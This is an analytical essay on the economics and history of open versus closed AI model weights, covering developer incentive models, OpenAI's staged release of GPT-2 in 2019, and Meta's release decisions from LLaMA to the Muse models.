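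Companies racing to develop AI may not slow down even when they bear the risk themselves. In a game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) adapts from earlier research, companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. The company in front at the end wins a prize, but its unsafe choices may then cause it a large loss. A company that publishes weights would bear only part of the resulting harm, so it would have even less reason to slow down.

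It is less clear how much developers of open models race. *Racing to Release* (2026) suggests that people who publish adapted versions of open models on Hugging Face may hurry to win attention while a model family is popular. Commey examined five releases. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published the weights on the day they announced the model, while Kimi K3's weights came 11 days after the announcement and the largest GPT-2 model's came 264 days after. But a same-day release doesn't prove haste, because the developer may have finished its tests before announcing anything.

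### When separate decisions protect the public

The examples so far have involved a harmful model. If releasing the model would instead be worth +1 to society, a single developer with unbiased but imperfect judgement will wrongly withhold it 16% of the time. Five independent developers with the same model will all withhold it only about once in 10,000 cases.

Separate decisions are most valuable if developers lean towards secrecy. If the income from closed access lowered every developer's estimate by 1, a single developer would publish the useful model only half the time, but at least one of five would publish it 97% of the time. At least one would also publish the harmful model (*V* = −1) 11% of the time, compared with 2% for a single developer. The public would be better off with five separate decisions than with one, unless harmful models were much more common or did far more damage.

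AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that developers already lean this way. It describes OpenAI and Meta as converging on opening weaker models while keeping their best ones closed, citing uncertain risks as a reason. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone has to rent essential technology from a few companies that can set the terms. It therefore recommends allowing open release by default and restricting it only on strong evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Kapoor and colleagues add that open weights let more people decide what a model may and may not do.

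In December 2026, open models were still only months behind closed ones, and the best came from a Chinese company that neither OpenAI nor Meta controlled. Open models can remain available when one developer stops releasing weights, but only if another is willing to pay for training a model and then give it away. AI Frontiers concedes that if training costs keep rising, only companies with profitable businesses elsewhere may be able to do this, and perhaps only for a time.

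## Economic models of what a developer gains by opening or closing weights

A company that pays to train a leading AI model and then gives it away must either expect to earn the money back elsewhere or care about something other than profit. Economists have mostly studied how such companies might earn the money back. They explain what determines *b*, the developer's own gain from publishing, and why *b* can be positive for one company and negative for another with the same model.

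### Selling something that goes with the model

Two products are complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as cheap printers increase demand for ink. AI models have several complements. People who download a model need processors to run it, so chip makers gain, as do the cloud companies from which many people rent processors. Other firms sell fine-tuning. An advertising company gains if cheap models help people make more of the posts and videos that its adverts appear beside.

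*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) gives the example of TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI systems. It works especially well with the specialised chips in Google's data centres, so giving it away brought customers to Google's cloud.

Suppose two companies have equally good models. One earns nearly all its money from its API, while the other has a cloud business and a social network that carries advertising. The table shows how publishing the weights would change each company's yearly profit.

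| | API company | Cloud and advertising company |
|---|---|---|
| Lost API sales | −$300 million | −$40 million |
| Savings from outsiders' improvements | +$30 million | +$30 million |
| Extra cloud hosting | $0 | +$60 million |
| Extra advertising | $0 | +$50 million |
| Total, *b* | −$270 million | +$100 million |

The API company keeps its weights closed and the other company publishes its weights, although the two models are equally dangerous. The second company would also stop publishing if its API business grew enough that it stood to lose more than $140 million.

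A company gains from a complement only if it captures enough of the extra demand. Any cloud company can host published weights, and Foster notes that Amazon offers DeepSeek's and Meta's models on its cloud. If rivals took all the hosting in the example, the second company's gain would fall to $40 million. Licences can prevent large rivals from taking some of the benefit. Meta's licence for Llama allowed free use only by companies with fewer than 700 million users, and Alibaba's licence for Qwen1.5 set the limit at 100 million.

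### Help from outsiders and pressure on rivals

Outsiders who adapt an open model find its faults and publish better ways to train it, and the developer can use this work in its next model. Jamison and Yu think this explains why companies open their models despite the short-term loss. They studied 95 open models from five developers and found that having 100 more outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the median was 0.17. The effect is large, but the estimate rests on 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant. Jamison and Yu also assume that companies choose openness to maximise long-run profit. If a founder published for ideological reasons, their method could count the founder's satisfaction as expected future income.

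*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) looked for a similar effect after Meta introduced its LLaMA model in February 2023. It compared about 6,400 language-model researchers with 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects, excluding Meta employees. The researchers' activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, rose by 40% to 140% relative to the programmers', depending on the method. Much else was happening in the field at the time, so LLaMA may not have caused all of the increase. Meta's rivals could also use the resulting research.

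Publishing weights can also make a company's tools the standard. If thousands of programmers build on a company's models, their work fits easily into the company's other products, a benefit Meta has cited. A widely used model also shows the skill of the people who made it, which may help the company recruit. Habibi notes that earlier research on open-source software identified both setting standards and displaying technical skill as motives.

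A company may also release its weights to hurt a competitor. If customers can get a similar model for free, the market leader has to cut its prices and has less money to train its next model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that the use of open and closed models in one marketplace shifted with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests the two compete for the same customers.

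This tactic is cheapest for a company that is behind, because few people would pay for its model anyway. Companies with a better model to sell can publish an older or smaller one. Three of the nine open models that Foster lists up to August 2025 were of this kind: Google's Gemma, xAI's Grok-1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Foster compares them to the free version of an app, which attracts people who may later pay for the full one.

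### Faster growth or immediate profit

Habibi also modelled the decision mathematically. In this analysis, a technology company has a language model that is better than the best open one, and owns a share of all the applications that could use it. In each period the company can publish its model permanently or sell access for another period. If it publishes, it loses the fees, but everyone who uses the model helps to improve it, which makes the company's own applications more profitable. If it keeps the model closed, only its own work improves it. Customers who find the fee too high use the open alternative and improve that instead, so the company charges less than would maximise its immediate income.

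The company publishes its weights if its lead over the open alternative is below a threshold, and sells access if the lead is larger. The threshold depends on the company's size. A company with few applications of its own gains little from a better model and prefers to collect fees. A company that owns most of the applications can improve the model almost as quickly without outside help. Companies in between have the strongest reason to publish.

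Habibi then considered what happens if outsiders become less effective at improving open models. A company with a small lead loses because it was relying on their help, while a company with a large lead gains because its open competitor improves more slowly. The company with the large lead therefore has a financial reason to lobby for restrictions on open models, whether or not those models are dangerous.

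Data on 86 models fit parts of this theory. For every 10 points added to a model's lead on a 100-point test of general knowledge, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open it. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to open a model than other for-profit developers. Once Habibi accounted for the lead, a model's absolute quality made almost no difference. Absolute quality should have mattered if developers were closing models they thought too capable to release safely. But the data end in early 2024, when even the best models posed less risk.

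Habibi's strongest assumption is that other people's use of a published model automatically improves it, but a bank that runs a model on its own computers may contribute nothing. If outside help is weak enough, the company in Habibi's analysis never publishes. The analysis also assumes that no rival changes its plans in response to the company's decisions.

### When the law rewards openness

Some laws give open models lighter duties, so a developer may open a model partly to qualify. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, model this as a game between a "generalist", which makes a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it to a particular field. A regulator first sets the level of openness a model needs to count as open source and the penalty for falling short. The penalty can represent the cost of the duties that open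 models are exempt from. The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue, the generalist chooses an openness level between 0 and 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

Greater openness makes the specialist's work cheaper. It costs the generalist licence fees, although it also brings a better reputation and lower hosting costs. The generalist prefers to close the model completely and pay the penalty *p* when

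*p* < *θ*(*δα*₁ + *α*₀ − *εα*₁ − *cα*₁).

Here *θ* is the openness the law requires, *α*₀ is the model's original performance and *α*₁ is its performance after the specialist's work, which also equals the revenue. By closing the model, the generalist keeps its share of the revenue (*δα*₁) and avoids the cost of opening it (*α*₀), but it gives up the reputational benefit (*εα*₁) and pays for hosting (*cα*₁). All else equal, a law that requires twice as much openness needs twice the penalty to be effective.

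Without regulation, the generalist closes a strong model but may partly open a weak one, which needs the specialist's improvements to sell. A well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off if the model is weak, but can at best move money from the generalist to the specialist if it is strong. A strict standard with too small a penalty makes both companies poorer without opening anything. If both the standard and the penalty are too high, the generalist withdraws the model.

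These results assume that more openness and better performance are generally good. The game accounts for safety risks only through what the generalist spends to manage them when it opens a model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider the risks themselves. The game has no competing generalist, so no developer opens a model to undercut a leader.

### Keeping customers after opening a model

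Opening a model can help a developer win customers at first but lose them later. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off over two periods. In the first, an incumbent developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to make its model, which a second company, the deployer, adapts into an application. In the second, a new developer offers a rival model at the low fee, and the deployer can switch.

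Openness makes the incumbent's model easier to adapt, but some of the published tools and information do the same for the rival's model. The deployer's experience favours the incumbent because it applies only to the incumbent's model. The deployer stays with the incumbent if *kQ*₁ ≥ *η*₁, where *Q*₁ is how much the deployer adapted and used the model in the first period, *k* is how much it learned from each unit of use, and *η*₁ is the incumbent's openness in that period.

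Xu and colleagues call the incumbent's three possible strategies Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The values in the table follow from their formulas and one of their numerical examples, in which full openness is 1.5.

| Strategy | Learning, *k* | First fee | First-period openness | Deployer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | up to 0.19 | 2.5 | 1.5 | switches |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | stays |
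| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | stays |

An incumbent that expects to lose the customer opens its model fully and charges as much as it can until then. If learning is strong enough to make the customer worth keeping, the incumbent restricts openness. If learning is even stronger, it can keep the customer with a low fee and a fairly open model.

If the government then requires full openness, an incumbent that was using the Dominate strategy can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee. The higher fee can discourage adaptation more than the extra openness encourages it. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if the loss in the first period exceeds the gain from easier switching in the second.

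With *k* at 0.26, the rule would reduce adaptation in the first period from 5.4 to 3.1 and raise it in the second from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare would fall by about 3%. But in this example the trap occurs only when *k* is above 0.257, and the analysis covers values up to 0.267. For values below 0.257, the rule would either increase welfare or leave it unchanged. The trap can also disappear if the deployer's experience is useful with the rival's model.

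Xu and colleagues assume that the incumbent can charge the same fee however open its model is. This assumption fits Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud. It is less realistic when a deployer can download the weights and run them on its own machines. They also assume that the competing models are equally capable, so the incumbent can't keep its customer by offering a better one.

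### Control without charging for the model

Foster's study has no equations. Foster draws on research into how large companies control their suppliers and customers, and examines the relationship between the developers of major models and the firms that use them. Foster calls a developer's approach "strategic market openness" when giving away something valuable serves the developer's wider commercial or political aims.

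Foster describes five arrangements. A developer can sell a finished AI product, or offer its model through an API on its own platform. A cloud company can offer many developers' models and earn money from the computing power used to run them. A developer can publish its model's weights but withhold the training data or restrict use of the weights through a licence. Or a developer can publish nearly everything, which few large companies do. In all but the last, the developer or cloud company keeps control of something that users need. A firm with a free model may still depend on Amazon for processors, or on Meta for the next version.

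The study's main weakness is that Foster infers companies' motives largely from their products and public statements, and doesn't test the explanation against others. Foster's explanation covers so many aims that almost any release could count as strategic. Foster concludes that the motives for openness are lasting, while Habibi's theory predicts more specifically that even a company with profitable complements will stop publishing when its lead becomes large enough.

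### Harm to outsiders

None of these four works counts the harm a published model might do to third parties. The company in Habibi's analysis considers only profit. Xu and colleagues measure welfare as the sum of gains to the developers, the deployer and the application's users, so their total omits the losses of someone defrauded with the model. They say a full assessment of an openness rule would have to include safety. Foster sets the wider risks aside to concentrate on economics.

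Economic models that account for harm include little detail about where profit comes from. Commey includes both harm and profit in the developer's payoff, but treats the profit from each policy as given. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a laboratory can let defenders use an AI model before attackers get it, and weighs the benefit to society against a fixed cost for each period of delay. Neither explains why that delay might cost an API company a lot but an advertising company little.

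The economic theories therefore can't establish whether a developer that closes its best model is protecting the public or its income. The best model is usually the one that earns the most through an API, and it may also be the most dangerous. It is easier to tell the two motives apart when they would lead to different decisions, as with a harmless model that would earn a lot through an API, or a dangerous one whose release would help the company sell something else.

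## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it had no API and no paying customers, so publishing the weights would not have cost it any sales. It withheld them anyway, saying that it feared misuse, and published them in stages over nine months. Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had been a non-profit, but during those nine months it set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

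### The announcement and the four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported record scores on several standard language tests. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water.

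OpenAI worried that people would use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abuse and automate spam. It therefore published only a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller model. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. As an example of fine-tuning, it described a version that wrote Amazon reviews with a chosen star rating, but it did not measure how much GPT-2 would help a spammer. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the risks. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

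| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the model published | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's main report on the process, describes February as the first step of a staged release. The February announcement contains no such plan. OpenAI wrote only that it would withhold the full model and discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it introduced the term "staged release", a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. OpenAI may have planned the later stages from the start, or its critics may have pushed it towards them.

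In May OpenAI justified the second stage partly by noting that many others could already train a model of that size. In August it said it planned to publish the largest model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model led it to reconsider. By 5 November, when Synced (2019) reported the final release, other developers had published larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

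### What OpenAI learned in the meantime

OpenAI shared the unreleased models with four research partners, either under agreements that ruled out commercial use or through a secure connection. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could detect its output. The other two, Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied misuse more directly.

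Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. In an early trial with hand-picked stories, 72% of one group of readers judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In the main study, no one selected the stories. OpenAI used each of three models to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of one article about a North Korean ship. For each model, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

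Readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more readers. OpenAI cited the small increase as a reason to publish the full model. This argument relied on marginal risk, and OpenAI had itself raised the baseline by publishing the 774-million-parameter model in August. The larger increase in credibility came with that model, which was already public when Kreps and McCain wrote up their results in October.

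The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The resulting models produced propaganda that mostly kept to each ideology's vocabulary and arguments. Grover, an existing detector, missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated, so even a few flagged posts from one account would be grounds for suspicion.

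OpenAI also built detectors for GPT-2's output. The simplest identified text from the smallest model with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. A better one reached about 95% on the largest model, but OpenAI did not think this was accurate enough to use on its own. If machines wrote 10,000 of a million posts, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time would catch 9,500 of them but also flag 49,500 posts written by people. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

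OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had written code to do either. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea. They caution that they could not observe skilled criminals or governments in the same way.

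The evidence was mixed when OpenAI published the full model. People found the text convincing, extremists could adapt the model and detection was unreliable, but nobody seemed to be misusing it. OpenAI could reasonably have decided either way. It had never specified what result would make it stop the release, so outsiders had no rule to check the decision against.

OpenAI also chose its own partners, and several of them co-wrote its report. The partners still published unflattering results, such as the propaganda Middlebury researchers generated with GPT-2. But a partner that hopes for early access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Solaiman and colleagues themselves warned against conflicts of interest when commercial developers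 share models privately.

### Copies, and what their makers did with them

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Some developers of similar models were also cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first held back the larger versions of their model, Grover, and Hugging Face decided not to release some of its models.

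Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had made a copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July. He had used free computing from Google, about 200 hours of his own time and €600 to €800. According to *The hacker learns to trust*, a post that collects the exchange, Leahy asked critics to change his mind. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI employees did not persuade him not to publish, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then convinced him. Leahy stood by most of his arguments about GPT-2, but he had come to think that researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built a truly dangerous model.

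Leahy turned out to have given up little by not releasing his copy of GPT-2. In *Addendum*, he reported that it scored 43.79 on a standard test of text prediction, where lower scores are better and GPT-2 scored 18.67. He thought it might write worse than the smallest model OpenAI had already published, though someone could have used it to build a stronger model faster.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their copy of GPT-2 in August. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Neither student had worked on language models before, yet their copy performed about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They argued that withholding the original achieved little if so many people could reproduce it, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

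Although others held back their models, one publication in late August let anyone download a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding. The policy therefore kept such a model out of circulation for about six months rather than nine.

### Safety or publicity

OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*. News outlets then ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI later said that it had not meant this, that it had been unsure whether the model was dangerous, and that its concern was with text generators in general.

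The day after OpenAI's announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the large model's results but no researchers he knew of had. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, in tweets collected by Packt Hub. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, called the announcement a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, because withholding the model made it seem more impressive and stopped others from checking the results. In an essay quoted by Zeus News, Zachary Lipton agreed that such technology posed some risk but saw nothing that distinguished GPT-2 from mainstream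 research.

OpenAI also had defenders, and the online magazine The Gradient published both sides. Hugh Zhang's article *OpenAI* urged full release and compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, another tool for making fakes. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued against such comparisons, saying that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

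The press campaign is weak evidence of a stunt. OpenAI said it wanted to make the public more sceptical of online text and to get other laboratories to discuss when to publish, and both aims required publicity. Press embargoes are also routine, and OpenAI had asked outsiders, including the language researcher Sam Bowman and the law professor Ryan Calo, to comment on drafts of its announcement. But if Gardner was right, journalists saw the full model's results before most of the people who could have judged how dangerous the model was, which is easier to explain if OpenAI wanted attention. OpenAI did not announce until May that it was sharing the larger models with outside researchers.

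In April 2018, ten months before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. This counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because it shows that OpenAI did not invent the argument for GPT-2. But an organisation that only wanted to keep valuable work to itself could have written the same sentence.

The damage to OpenAI's scientific standing is also ambiguous evidence of its motives. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, later recalled in *Import AI 375* that the decision was extremely unpopular (Clark, 2024). He wrote that people saw it as odd marketing, a betrayal of academic norms, or the work of young people who did not understand the world. The lost goodwill suggests that OpenAI acted out of caution only if it expected this reaction rather than admiration.

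OpenAI's later work is better evidence that it was sincere. After making headlines in February, it negotiated with partners, built detectors and published findings on how people could misuse its model, none of which a publicity stunt would have required. Some of this work may have been meant to answer critics, but it seems most likely that OpenAI was genuinely worried and also welcomed the attention.

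### Safety or money

In March 2019, less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI introduced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the original non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any profit above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July, while OpenAI was still withholding the two largest versions of GPT-2.

The Guardian's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story* (2026), an opinion article by an AI researcher, presents this as the start of a pattern in which OpenAI proclaims how dangerous AI is and investors hear how powerful it is. The order of events is consistent with that account, but the article gives no evidence that fear of GPT-2 influenced Microsoft. OpenAI published GPT-2's test scores anyway, and investors could have learned from those what the company was capable of. If OpenAI had released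 the full model in February, Microsoft could also have tried it.

Raising money does not prove that the safety concerns were insincere, because an organisation that sincerely wanted to build advanced AI safely would still need to pay for computing. The public documents of 2019 do not include evidence that could settle the question, such as internal messages about how withholding GPT-2 would look to investors.

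The change of corporate form created a conflict of interest, whatever anyone's motives were, because OpenAI now gained financially from a reputation for powerful technology. A new company takes time to plan, so OpenAI's leaders probably already had this interest in February. The journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days at OpenAI's office, reported a gap between what the organization said in public and how it worked in private, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). Her finding concerned OpenAI as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-2.

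The full release in November is evidence against a plan to sell GPT-2, because customers could now run it for free. OpenAI could still have withheld the model earlier to attract publicity or investment, since it had both by November and larger models were available elsewhere.

### Looking back

By 2024 Clark had moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and thought that OpenAI had predicted the right kinds of misuse but misjudged their timing and severity. Everything on OpenAI's list happened, but mostly much later and with much better models. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-quality text to make money, was not on the list. OpenAI had imagined what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few wrongdoers had OpenAI's skills, and misuse spread only once anyone could use the technology through a simple website.

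Clark also regretted that OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its warnings. For example, it had named online impersonation as a danger without testing that claim. His criticism is more credible than the same criticism from a rival because he was criticizing his own work.

Clark's suspicion that withholding GPT-2 encouraged people to copy it is plausible, because Gokaslan and Cohen set out partly to show how easy it was to copy. Publishing the model at once might have led to fewer copies, but it would not necessarily have been safer, because anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 could have downloaded the original in February.

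Keeping the weights secret could not have worked for long, because the cost of training such a model was falling. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost up to $100,000 in 2019 and no more than $500 five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the later cost of a comparable model at about $20.

Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's 2019 report, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some experts still recommended staged release, but that it depends on keeping the weights secure between stages. When Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion to users in 2022 before publishing the weights, somebody leaked them within 12 days.

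### A decision that cost little

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 shows that a developer can delay publishing its weights and study the risks even when no law requires it. But OpenAI gave up no sales by waiting, and it may have gained attention and investors. Its own gain from publishing at once (*b* in the earlier economic model) was small and perhaps negative, so even a selfish developer might have waited.

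Because GPT-2 was a weak model, its staged release reveals little about how OpenAI would judge a model capable of serious damage. If OpenAI was too cautious, the main harm to others was a delay of up to nine months in using a model that soon had free substitutes. If it had been too bold, the harm would probably have been modest too.

OpenAI had more money at stake with GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2. In June 2020 it offered access through an API, its first commercial product, instead of releasing the weights. It said that the income would pay for research, that few people could run such a large model themselves, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. All three reasons may have been sincere, but OpenAI now had a financial motive as well as a safety motive to withhold the weights. It never published them, and it released no open-weight language model after GPT-2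 until 2025.

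## Meta's decisions from LLaMA to Muse, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI stopped publishing its best language models when it began to sell access to them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned nearly all its money from advertising, and from 2023 to 2025 it gave away the weights of its leading models. In 2026 it began to sell access too, and kept its best models closed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained several of these decisions, so outsiders can compare his reasons with the changes in Meta's business at the time.

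| Date | Model | Weights | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Sent to approved researchers | Research only |
| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Published | Free, except for the largest companies |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Published | Free, except for the largest companies |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 | Published, except for the largest version | As before, but closed to developers based in the EU |
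| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept | Meta's own apps and a trial API |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published | Free for any use |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Kept | API and subscriptions |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Published | Free for "many developers" |

### A research model gets out

Meta announced LLaMA less than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Academics and other researchers could apply for the weights but could not use them commercially. Meta said it was limiting access to prevent misuse. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a BitTorrent download. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not stop people from sharing them.

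Meta learned things from the leak that it might not have learned from a controlled release. Volunteers soon had the smaller versions running on laptops, and a Stanford team spent less than $600 fine-tuning one to follow instructions. In May 2023 a Google engineer wrote in a memo, which also leaked, that Meta was the one clear winner because many outsiders were improving its model for free. No disaster came to light, although nobody could see what most people did with their copies.

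In July Meta published Llama 2 and allowed commercial use, even though two US senators had written to Zuckerberg the month before to complain about the leak. Zuckerberg said that openness would improve safety because more people could find and fix problems. Meta would also have struggled to charge much for Llama 2, because OpenAI's GPT-4 had come out in March and was clearly better. The apparent lack of harm, the free labour and the weak market position all favoured release, so it is hard to tell from the decision which of them mattered most.

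In one sign that safety testing influenced Meta's decisions, the company held back a version with 34 billion parameters, saying its testers had not had enough time to attack it and look for weaknesses. The delay did Meta little harm, however, because it published a larger version, with 70 billion parameters, the same day.

### Giving away what Meta did not sell

The largest version of Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and performed about as well as the best closed models on Meta's tests. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep a few companies from controlling it.

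Zuckerberg was just as frank about Meta's own interests. Apple sets the rules for Meta's apps on iPhones, and he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. If Llama became the standard, Meta could also use the tools that others built around it. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, quotes him as saying that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed developers.

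Meta was in the same position as the cloud and advertising company in the earlier example, which gained from publishing because it had few API sales to lose. Zuckerberg's reasoning implied that Meta might decide differently if it ever had such sales. But according to Nolan, he had also said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to publish, so he did not invent the safety exception when the business changed.

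### Licences that protected Meta

Meta's licences show more directly what it wanted to protect. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a Llama model's release needed Meta's permission to use it, which Meta could refuse. A start-up that grew past the limit later kept its rights, so the clause affected only companies that were already that large.

Zuckerberg told investors in July 2023 that the clause was there because cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be reselling Llama, and he thought Meta should get part of the revenue. He did not expect much of it soon. A court filing made public in March 2025 showed that Meta had revenue-sharing deals with companies that hosted Llama, so selling access to models was a small business for Meta even while it was giving them away.

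The Llama 2 licence also barred anyone from using the model's output to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 on, Meta allowed this if the new model's name began with "Llama", so the condition advertised Meta's models. By 2026 Zuckerberg was arguing that US policy should protect distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Each position suits the companies that hold it, because a company that is behind can learn more from its rivals' models than they can learn from its own. But Meta had relaxed its rule in 2024, when it was close to the leading developers.

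Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed it as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes the head of OpenUK, an industry body, as saying that it has no commercial restrictions. Two months later Meta released the larger and far more capable Muse Spark Open under its own, stricter licence, with what it called limited commercial terms.

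License clauses about user numbers or product names do nothing to prevent fraud, so they are good evidence that Meta wanted to protect its income and brand. They are weaker evidence about why it released the models, because a company that released its weights purely out of conviction could still object to Amazon making money from them.

### LeCun's convictions

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was its best-known advocate of openness until the end of 2025. He had set up the company's AI research laboratory in 2013, which later produced LLaMA.

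He expected people to eventually get most of their information through AI assistants, so he wanted assistants to be as varied as the press. He did not believe that a few American companies could represent the world's languages and values. He also thought that existing language models understood too little about the world to be very dangerous, and dismissed fears that AI would wipe out humanity. In October 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading such fears in a way that could lead governments to ban open AI.

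In terms of the earlier theory, LeCun thought the benefit to others (*e*) was very high and the expected harm (*h*) very low. Someone who sincerely holds these views would publish weights regardless of the effect on the company's income. But his views also suited his employer. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that the open platform would win, which is a commercial forecast as much as a principle.

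LeCun's influence may have made Meta's early releases easier, and it probably shaped how Meta's researchers saw the risks, but it does not explain the company's later turn away from open weights or its return to them. In July 2025, while he was still chief scientist, The New York Times reported that leaders of a new AI group at Meta had discussed developing a closed model instead of finishing the largest version of Llama 4. He left a few months later to found a start-up, and Meta went back to publishing weights in August 2026.

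### From Llama 4 to a model for sale

Meta published two versions of Llama 4 in April 2025 and described a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still in training. Users were disappointed. According to Fortune (2026), the version Meta had submitted to a popular ranking was not the one it published, and critics accused the company of training on test questions, which an executive denied. After leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different tests.

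Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, in a deal worth $14 billion, according to Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026). Wang took charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, named after a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at everything.

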